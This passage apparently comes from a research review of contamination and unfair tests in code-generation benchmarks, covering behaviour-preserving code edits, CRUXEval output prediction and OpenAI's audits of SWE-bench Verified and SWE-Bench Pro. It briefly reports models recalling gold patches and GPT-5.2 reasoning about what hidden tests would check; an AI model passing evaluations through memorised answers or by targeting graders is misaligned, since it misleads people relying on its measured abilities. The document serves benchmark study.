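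Zou and colleagues also ran a plagiarism detector on accepted programs from GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the official solution was 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Grok 4 Fast. They found no drop in scores after the models' cutoffs. The three checks together make widespread verbatim recall of the official solutions unlikely. They are less informative about near copies, because a model could learn the idea from a contestant's solution or a written explanation and then produce code that looks nothing like the official program.

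### Fresh tasks of matched difficulty

Researchers can also write new tasks that resemble the old ones and compare a model's scores on both. For the toy task, a new version might ask for the sum of the multiples of three. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that solves the old tasks but not the new ones has probably memorised something. Researchers can check the difficulty by testing a model trained before either set existed, which should score about the same on both. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on data quality for code models, recommends that any contamination analysis include results on such matched tasks.

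Comparisons between older and newer problems are easy to misread when the two sets aren't matched for difficulty and number of tests. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) asked models to predict the output of correct programs. OpenAI's o1 model, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded on 97.4% of the programs it had written for HumanEval, but only 64.0% of those it had written for LiveCodeBench problems from after its cutoff. The newer problems were harder, and success on a program required correct predictions for all its tests, which averaged 14.6 per program instead of 6.9, so memorisation may have played no part in the gap.

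Comparing several models on the same two benchmarks reduces this problem, because a difference in difficulty between the benchmarks affects every model. LiveCodeBench made this comparison using HumanEval+ and its own easy problems. Base models and most commercial models had similar scores on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. DeepSeek-Instruct-1.3B, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Two other open models beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench.

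The paper describes this as possible overfitting to HumanEval. Recall of its tasks would produce the pattern, but so would fine-tuning on many short Python exercises in the same style, which would make the models familiar with the type of task without showing them the answers. The paper also suggests that the open models' fine-tuning data may have lacked variety. Researchers can also look for memorisation by editing the programs themselves, which the next section covers.

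### Models that guess the benchmark's reading

If a task description has several sensible readings and a model nearly always picks the one that the hidden tests require, the model may have seen the task before. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this pattern detectable in MBPP by adapting the benchmark into MBUPP, described in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*. They rewrote the descriptions and added a set of tests for each reasonable reading, up to 16 extra sets for a single task. A program passes if it satisfies any one set.

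One task is to write a function that converts a binary number to decimal. The input could be the number 100 or the text "100", and the output could be the number 4 or the text "4". Another task is to write a function "to detect non-prime numbers". The original tests give the function a single number and check for a true or false result, but GPT-4-Turbo once wrote a function that takes a list and returns the non-primes in it.

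The models saw only the description, without the example tests in MBPP's standard prompt. Uniyal and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 25 programs passed. With the original descriptions, GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 78.5% when the other readings also counted. With the new descriptions as well, it solved 88.2%. Many of its apparent failures were therefore reasonable programs that the original tests rejected.

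The evidence for memorisation is that GPT-4-Turbo's 25 programs for a task tended to satisfy fewer different sets of tests with MBPP's original wording than with the new wording. Uniyal and colleagues take this as a hint that the original wording steers the model towards an interpretation from its training data.

This only hints at memorisation, because more programs passed with the new descriptions, and that alone would increase the number of different sets they satisfied. The original reading may also be the most natural one for many tasks. Under the original tests, the scores of all five models rose by 3 to 7 points with the new descriptions, when they should have fallen if the models had been relying on their memory of the wording. However, the benefit of clearer descriptions could have outweighed any such loss.

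Mistakes in MBPP would provide a sharper test for memorisation. One task asks for a function that splits a string at lowercase letters, and the original test expects "bC" and "d" for the input "AbCd". Uniyal and colleagues list this as an error. If a model given only the task description wrote a function that returned exactly that output, memorisation would be the most likely explanation.

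## Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

If a researcher edits code without changing its behaviour, a model that works out what the code does should answer as well as before, but one that relies on remembering the original text may do worse. A model can also do worse because the edited code is harder to read, and it is often unclear which is the cause.

### The edits

This function solves the toy task (return the sum of the even numbers up to n) with a loop. Its `else` branch adds nothing and is there only so that an edit can swap the two branches.

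```python
def even_sum(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += i
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` | `uq7`, everywhere it appears |
| Mirrored comparison | `i % 2 == 0` | `0 == i % 2` |
| Swapped branches | If `i % 2 == 0`, add `i`; otherwise add 0 | If `not i % 2 == 0`, add 0; otherwise add `i` |
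| For-to-while loop | `for i in range(1, n + 1):` | `i = 1`, then `while i <= n:`, with `i += 1` at the end of each round |
| Dead code | Nothing | `if False: total = 99` |

Loop unrolling takes one or more rounds out of a loop and writes them separately. Here the loop has become a `while` loop that stops one round early, and the last round comes after it:

```python
def even_sum(n):
    total = 0
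    i = 1
    while i <= n - 1:
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += i
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    if i <= n:
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += i
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

Most edits on this list require a particular construct, such as a loop, branch or comparison. The formula program, which calculates k(k + 1) directly, has none of these, so only renaming and adding dead code apply to it.

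An edit can also change a program's behaviour by mistake. If a `for` loop contains `continue`, which skips to the next round, a careless conversion to a `while` loop will skip `i += 1`, the line that advances the counter, and the program may never stop. Researchers usually check for such mistakes by running tests. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, applied each of their 14 edits everywhere it would fit in three Python projects with almost 43,000 tests between them, and no test result changed. They note that this does not prove the programs are equivalent.

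### Three kinds of experiment

| What the researcher changes | What the model must produce | Example | Does the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, or a half-written program in it | A program | Rename `even_sum` to `evenSum` and ask for the function | No |
| A complete program | Its output for a given input | Rename `total` and ask what `even_sum(5)` returns | No, it is still 6 |
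| The task, with almost the same wording | A program | Ask for the sum of the odd numbers | Yes |

The experiment in the bottom row is a useful control for the other two. A model that reproduces the old solution will fail when the task changes, while a model that is only sensitive to wording should also do worse when only the wording changes.

### ReCode and the worst case

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) made over 30 kinds of edit to prompts from HumanEval and MBPP. Some edits changed the task description, for example by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, or translating it into German and back. Others changed the function's name. For edits to syntax and formatting, they put the first half of the reference solution in the prompt, edited it, and asked the model to finish the function.

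A very small edit could cause a failure. One MBPP task is to write a function called `remove_lowercase`, which removes lowercase letters from a text. CodeGen-16B-mono, an open code model, solved it. When the function name was changed to `removeLowercase`, the model wrote a function that converted the text to lower case instead.

ReCode measures the worst case. For each edit, the team made five random versions of every prompt, and the model got credit only if it solved all five. To extend this to pass@k, the model writes n programs for each version. Let r be the number of rounds, out of n, in which its programs for all five versions are correct. Then

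robust pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

This is the usual formula with r in place of the number of passing programs. The main results use one program per version and are stricter still, because the model had to solve every version of every edit in a group. These are the scores for CodeGen-16B-mono:

| Edits to | HumanEval, unedited | HumanEval, worst case | MBPP, unedited | MBPP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
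| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Formatting | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The unedited scores are higher in the bottom two rows because the prompt already contained half of the solution.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were most sensitive to syntax. However, a worst-case score can be very low even if each edit does little harm. The syntax group has six edits with five versions each, and a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version would solve all 30 only about 4% of the time. In practice the effect is smaller, because the versions are not independent and some may be identical. Even so, the table is better evidence of how often at least one of many edits causes a failure than of how much a typical edit lowers performance.

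Some of the edits also changed the meaning. In one MBPP description, replacing words with synonyms turned "string" into "chain", which is not a programming term for text. When five people compared edited prompts with the originals, a majority judged the meaning fully preserved in 90% of cases.

An edit can also turn a failure into a success, which is another sign that the model's answers are unstable, so Wang and colleagues counted changes in both directions. The average worst-case score rose from 17.4% for the 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen-mono to 21.7% for the 16-billion-parameter version, but the share of tasks on which some edit changed the result also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. The larger model solved more of the unedited tasks, so edits could turn more of its successes into failures.

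Comparing scores before and after an edit also doesn't show how the model failed. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) points out that a drop in pass@k could come from an early mistake in the model's reasoning, a moment of uncertainty, or a gradual drift away from the right approach.

### Editing a whole software project

Mahmud and colleagues measured average drops instead of worst cases, and used much larger tasks. They took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real software project. They ran four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). To make an edited version of a project, their program picked three kinds of edit at random and applied them to randomly chosen files and to the files that the original human fix had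 changed. It did not edit the tests.

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single failure after an edit proves little. The team ran each agent 20 times on the original project and 20 times on edited versions, with a new version for each run. A new version each time gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs. Suppose there are R runs in total and K runs on each version. The variance of the average success rate is then

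(Kσ² + ν) / R

where σ² is the variation in difficulty between versions and ν is the agent's own variation from run to run. This is smallest when K is 1.

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The fall was statistically significant in six of them, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

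On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other. The model had the same training data in both, so memorisation alone cannot explain the difference.

On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs also cost 4% to 23% more on edited projects, so the edits could affect an agent even when its success rate hardly changed.

Some failures had nothing to do with memorisation. Two of the edits added dead code containing words from the issue report, and when Claude Opus 4.5 searched one project for such a word, the irrelevant matches misled it. In another project, MiniMax M2.5 noticed the edits in the project's history and undid them all before making its fix, so that run tested the original project again.

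### Changing the task but not its look

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, ran the control experiment using MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks call functions from many software libraries. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution, then updated the description to match while keeping as much of the wording as it could. Separately, it reworded the original descriptions without changing the tasks.

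The table gives the average relative loss, which is 1 minus the ratio of the new score to the old, with any gain counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Description reworded, same task | Task changed, similar description |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

Scores changed little when tasks were reworded, but fell sharply when the task itself changed and the wording stayed familiar. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 30.8% of the original BigCodeBench tasks but about 17% of the changed ones, a relative drop of 44%. Added difficulty is not a good explanation, because four programmers judged 79% of the changed BigCodeBench tasks about as difficult as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier.

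To check whether the models were reusing the old solutions, the team multiplied the relative loss by a similarity score from 0 to 1, which compares the structure and text of the model's new program with those of the original reference solution. On BigCodeBench, Llama 3.1 8B had a relative loss of 0.44 and a similarity of 0.21, giving an index of about 0.09. The low similarity suggests that the model was not usually copying the old solution outright.

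The team calls this the Harmful Memorization Index, but says that a high value does not prove that a task was in the training data. For example, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on some BigCodeBench tasks, its index on the tasks they had held back rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The model had probably learned patterns from similar tasks and applied them where they didn't fit.

### CRUXEval and output prediction

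In output prediction, the model is given a program and an input and must predict the output. The benchmark's designers run the program to get the right answer, and the harness compares the model's answer with it. Because the model doesn't write a program, weak tests can't accept an incorrect one, but a lucky guess still counts as correct.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is CRUXEval, published in 2024. It has 800 short Python functions that Code Llama wrote, each with an input and its output. The prompt shows the function and an unfinished assertion such as `assert f(17) == ??`, and the model fills in the value. LiveCodeBench has a similar set of 479 questions based on human solutions to contest problems.

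In *CodeCrash*, Lam (2025) edited both sets and tested 17 models. A combination of structural edits lowered the models' scores by more than 14 percentage points, and misleading text lowered them by more than 11. According to *TREAT* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, the structural edits combine renaming, rewritten expressions and junk code, while the misleading text includes comments that contradict the code and `print` statements with similar messages. An added `print` statement leaves a function's return value unchanged but alters what the program prints, so it preserves behaviour only if the harness ignores printed text. An error caused by a false comment is not evidence of memorisation.

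Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval. One set of edits restructured the programs by swapping operands and branches, converting loops and inserting dead code. The other replaced the variable names with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. The new names therefore looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program. These are the results for six of the models:

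| Model | Original programs | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.5% | 27.5% | 16.0% |

Most models lost only a few points, but GPT-5.2 lost about 23 under either kind of edit.

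The team also left the programs unchanged and mutated the inputs, much as Liu and colleagues did for HumanEval+. For 684 of the programs, they found ten new inputs that ran without an error. Their strict measure, program-level strict robustness, is the share of programs for which the model predicts all ten new outputs correctly. They reason that a model that understands a program should predict the correct output for every input.

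The strict measure, which counts a program only if the model gets all ten new inputs right, falls quickly even when errors are rare. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.6% of the new inputs but got all ten right for only 82.8% of programs. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 79.6% and 56.1%. If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of programs, which means that many of its errors must have been concentrated in the same programs.

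### Why GPT-5.2 lost 23 points

Spiess and colleagues asked the same questions again with a new prompt, leaving the programs unchanged. The prompt told the models to track the type of every variable and to report an error if the program would raise one.

| Model | Prompt | Original inputs | New inputs | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
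| GPT-5.2 | New | 76.2% | 76.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Original | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | New | 97.1% | 96.9% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | New | 99.4% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The new prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score from 99.1% to 76.2% while the programs and inputs stayed the same. Renaming or restructuring had caused about the same drop.

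Memorisation could explain part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, more than a year after CRUXEval came out, so the functions and their answers could have been in its training data. The best evidence is that GPT-5.2 scored 19.5 points lower on the new inputs than on the old ones under the original prompt, since a memorised answer doesn't help with a new input. The new inputs don't seem to be much harder, because Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.6 points on them and two Qwen2.5 Instruct models gained slightly.

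But under the new prompt, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.2 points higher on the original inputs than on the new ones. If it had memorised the answers, it should have kept some advantage on the original inputs, because those inputs and their functions had not changed. Memorisation would fit this result only if recall depended on the exact instructions in the original prompt. That is possible, since the original prompt was also public, but such memorisation would be unusually narrow.

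GPT-5.2 was also very sensitive to the prompt in another test. When prompted for an output value with no mention of errors, it named the right error for only 14.8% of inputs that crash the program. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction about errors and an example, the figure rose to 80.6%. The longer prompt also caused GPT-5.2 to predict errors that would not occur in about 4% of cases where it had previously given the right value. The team could not explain the rest of its losses.

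The models' default settings also made the comparison uneven. The team used the defaults for all three commercial models because developers often do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that this model's reasoning effort defaults to "none", so it answers without a separate reasoning stage. It adds that prompting is important at this setting and suggests asking the model to think or outline its steps first, but CRUXEval's prompt tells the model not to output anything extra. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page, OpenAI models older than GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, default to medium effort. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that Gemini 3 defaults to high.

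So GPT-5.2 probably answered immediately, while the other two models reasoned first. This would explain why it did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model and that compression made it more robust, but the difference in reasoning settings is a simpler explanation.

GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original questions, but between 75.8% and 79.6% with renamed programs, restructured programs, new inputs or a new prompt. The settings do not explain the 99%. The model may have memorised answers tied to the original prompt, or that run may have been done differently, though the paper gives no sign of this. Repeating the test at a fixed reasoning level, with some new functions written after the model's cutoff, would help settle the question. If GPT-5.2 scored about 76% on the new functions under the original prompt, memorisation would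 be the likely explanation for the 99%.

### Drops of up to 70 points

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report much larger drops. They tested nine models on the output-prediction questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, adding GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in a revised version. Most models had up to five attempts, with a prompt to retry after each wrong answer.

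For LiveCodeBench, experts also read the explanations behind the models' correct answers. In one case, CodeGemma correctly predicted that a function would return `False` but described the program wrongly. The experts classed 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers as guesses based on flawed reasoning, but only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. This suggests that weaker models often get the right output by luck, although an explanation doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

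The paper applied five edits: renaming, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, for-to-while conversion and loop unrolling. Unrolling appeared to do the most damage, with Gemini 3's score on LiveCodeBench falling from 100% to 29.6%. The paper concludes that even the best models depend on the surface form of a program.

Their own tables suggest a different explanation. The next table shows how much of its original score each of five models kept after unrolling.

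| Model | LiveCodeBench, before and after | Share kept | CRUXEval, before and after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 33.2% → 10.9% | 33% | 30.9% → 8.9% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% → 9.4% | 24% | 26.5% → 6.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% → 18.4% | 29% | 59.6% → 16.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% → 29.0% | 30% | 86.0% → 23.0% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% → 29.6% | 30% | 76.8% → 24.4% | 32% |

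The other four models also kept between 24% and 32% of their scores on both benchmarks. It would be strange for unrolling to cut scores by almost the same proportion for a 3-billion-parameter model that often guesses and for a model that got every original question right. Memorisation doesn't explain it either, because Mistral 7B came out in 2023, before LiveCodeBench existed, and kept 32% of its score there.

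The pattern makes sense if unrolling was possible for only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska say that they edited only "applicable statements", but they report each score as a share of all the programs in the benchmark. Gemini 3's 29.6% is 142 of the 479 LiveCodeBench programs, and GPT-5.2's 29.0% is 139. If only 142 programs had a suitable loop, Gemini 3 got all of them right and GPT-5.2 got 98%, about the same as before the edit. Counting the other programs as failures would then explain the entire drop of 70 points. This is an inference from their tables, since they don't say how they treated programs that an edit could not change.

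*SemRep* (2026), which reused ReCode's edits, avoided this problem by leaving out KernelBench. That benchmark's inputs consist mainly of calls to the PyTorch library, so the edits could change little in them. Another solution is to report scores before and after an edit only for the programs that the edit changed.

Almost every program has a variable to rename, so renaming should show little of this effect. Eight of the nine models scored higher on both benchmarks after renaming. Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 62.6% to 76.6% on LiveCodeBench, even though the new names were random letters. Each program had up to two edited versions. If a program counted as correct when the model got either version right, the extra chance would explain the rise. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder both failed to predict the output in five rounds after `arr` was renamed to `eAJMfVcq`, yet both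 models gained about 14 points on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

Gemini 3 was the exception. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 68.1% after renaming. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% under the same edit, so nearly all the programs must have been suitable for it, and this drop needs another explanation. The two studies also disagree about Gemini 3 on CRUXEval:

| CRUXEval programs | Spiess and colleagues (Gemini 3 Pro) | Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (Gemini 3) |
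|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Renamed | 98.4% | 66.2% |
| Restructured | 95.8% (four kinds of edit) | 29.1% (for-to-while), 41.2% (swapped branches) |

The restructured programs are hard to compare, because many CRUXEval functions may have no loop or `else` branch. But the studies differ by 22 points even on the same unedited programs, which is more than most of the effects that either study attributes to an edit. The lower score comes from the study that allowed up to five attempts. Gemini 3 failed 23.2% of the unedited programs in that study, but got about two-thirds of those right in at least one edited version. Many of its failures may have come from the set-up, such as the five-minute time limit or replies that the harness could not read, rather than from difficulty with the programs. The two studies also used different prompts, and may have used different versions or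 settings of the model.

### Separating memory from sensitivity

A model that has memorised the answers can still pass these tests, because a behaviour-preserving edit doesn't change the correct output. If the model recognises the function under its new names, it can repeat the old answer. Yang and colleagues' experiment with disguised copies of HumanEval showed that models can carry over what they memorised from one version of a text to another.

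Changing the input as well removes this possibility, because the old answer is then usually wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, did this for whole software projects. They hid the expected value in an existing test and asked the model to predict it from the project's code. They also had a language model rewrite the tests' inputs and outputs while keeping the logic the same. All seven models scored lower on the rewritten tests, which the team takes as evidence that the models partly relied on memory. But the rewritten values may also have been harder to work with, since developers often choose simple values for their tests and a language model asked for something different may not.

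Most of this work lacks a comparison with code that the model cannot have seen. Suppose renaming lowers a model's CRUXEval score by 20 points. If the score also drops by 20 points on similar functions written after the model's training cutoff, the model is sensitive to names, and the result is not evidence of memorisation. If the score drops by only 5 points on the new functions, the other 15 are evidence that the model relied on remembered text. Both sets would need the same prompt, the same reasoning setting and only programs that the edit can change. Neither Spiess and colleagues nor Orvalho and Kwiatkowska included this comparison, so the drops they report cannot show how much of a model's original score came from memory.

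## Tests taken from real software projects

Most of the benchmarks covered so far test whether a model can write a short, standalone program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a problem from a real software project, and the model must change the project's code to solve it. The harness then runs tests that the project's developers wrote. These tasks are more realistic, but the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix can fail them.

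### From a resolved issue to a task

Open-source projects on GitHub record bug reports and feature requests as issues. Developers resolve an issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench contains resolved issues from 12 Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request's code changes are the reference solution, often called the gold patch, and a model's patch must pass the pull request's tests.

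The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A model's patch must pass every test in both groups. The model sees the issue and the old code, but not the tests used to grade its patch.

Suppose a project contains the toy example's rounding program as a function, and a user reports that `even_sum(7)` returns 20 instead of 12. The developer who fixes the bug writes a helper function called `half_down`, which halves a number and drops the remainder, and adds two tests:

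```python
assert even_sum(7) == 12
assert half_down(7) == 3
```

Both tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, so both become fail-to-pass tests. An older test, `assert even_sum(10) == 30`, becomes a pass-to-pass test. A model that replaces `round(n / 2)` with `n // 2` has fixed the bug, but it fails the second test because it never created `half_down`, a name the issue doesn't mention. If the test file imports `half_down` in its first line, Python stops with an error, and even the older test fails.

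Dropping the second test would remove that problem but leave the tests weak, because a patch that returned 12 for n = 7 and changed nothing else would pass. Neither fault matters much for the project itself, because reviewers can read the fix in the pull request and need tests only to confirm that it works.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to filter unfair tasks out of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 of the tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used it as a standard measure of progress in coding for about 18 months.

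### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

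They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require details of the original fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Too wide: the tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, which are the ones most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500, but this is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362. O3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution but may also accept wrong ones.

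One of the narrow tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The original fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a model can add the types to the diagrams correctly and still fail with an import error before any test runs, as in the `half_down` example.

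In one wide task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with a function called `nthroot_mod`. The task description includes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that a reasonable fix could fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One flagged task is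 to stop a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the user's own input, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and then retested 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is better evidence of unfair rejections than the 61% alone. Counting all the newly accepted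 patches would raise the agents' scores by 7 to 12 percentage points.

These findings also affect research that treats a failed test as proof of a bad patch. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the project's maintainers would reject. METR considered this fairly reasonable because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, but that screening evidently missed many.

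### Names supplied from memory

A model that has memorised a project's later code can pass a test that depends on an unstated name. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests use a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to an `edit_only` parameter that Django might have added in version 4.1 or 4.2. The reasoning also discussed what the hidden tests would check, and included the observation that the code provided seemed to date from just before those versions.

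GPT-5.2 could have done this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the parameter. A programmer who had used a later version might also know about it, but an equally good programmer who knew only the old version would probably fail. Strict tests therefore give contaminated models a larger advantage, because the tests reject equally good patches from models that don't know the original fix.

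OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to find out how much they had memorised. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much of the answer, and OpenAI reviewed its published examples by hand. It concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

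Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest example. Given only the ID of a task about Django usernames, it returned details of the description and the complete fix, with the correct line numbers. The fix changed `$` to `\Z` in two patterns so that a username could no longer end with a line break.

The other two published examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about Django's login code and reproduced the fix's new condition word for word, including a password check that wasn't in the hint. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. The real fix checks the condition after looking for the username under another field name, such as email. GPT-5.2's version stops before that lookup, so it would break logins that supply an email address that way.

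Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that every model receives with the task. GPT-5's question had also included the fact that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The reply is good evidence that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but it doesn't show that Claude had memorised the fix.

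OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced strong evidence of memorisation, or how much memorisation had raised any model's score. It also did not try the same questions on tasks too recent for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often a model can guess a short fix from a hint. A questioner that knows the answer may also draw out text that the model would not recall during ordinary work. Searching the training data avoids that last problem. Prathifkumar (2025) cites a study that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, after experts had checked the automatic matches. The search does not show whether StarCoder could recall those tasks, and the figure may be very different for other models.

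### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder signs of memorisation on this benchmark, and none had reproduced a complete gold patch. To help avoid unstated requirements, each task supplements the problem description with a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces, such as the names of functions that the tests will call.

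In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30%. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

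The faults fell into four main types: overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, tests that checked too little, and misleading descriptions. The first two are the problems that the first audit called "narrow" and "wide". Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for overly strict tests.

Despite all this, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The leading model passed 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review left only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

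Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The agent-assisted review gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers gave it in 9.4% (about 69). Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the first count and at least 36 by the second. It must have passed those despite strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

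A strict test rejects some correct fixes, but a model can still pass it by guessing the original developer's choices. Those choices are often conventional, and the surrounding code may contain similar names and messages to imitate. Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged four tasks from the set of good ones. The tests for those tasks did depend on unstated choices, such as the order of a list or the exact wording of an error message, but nearly all the top agents had made the expected choice.

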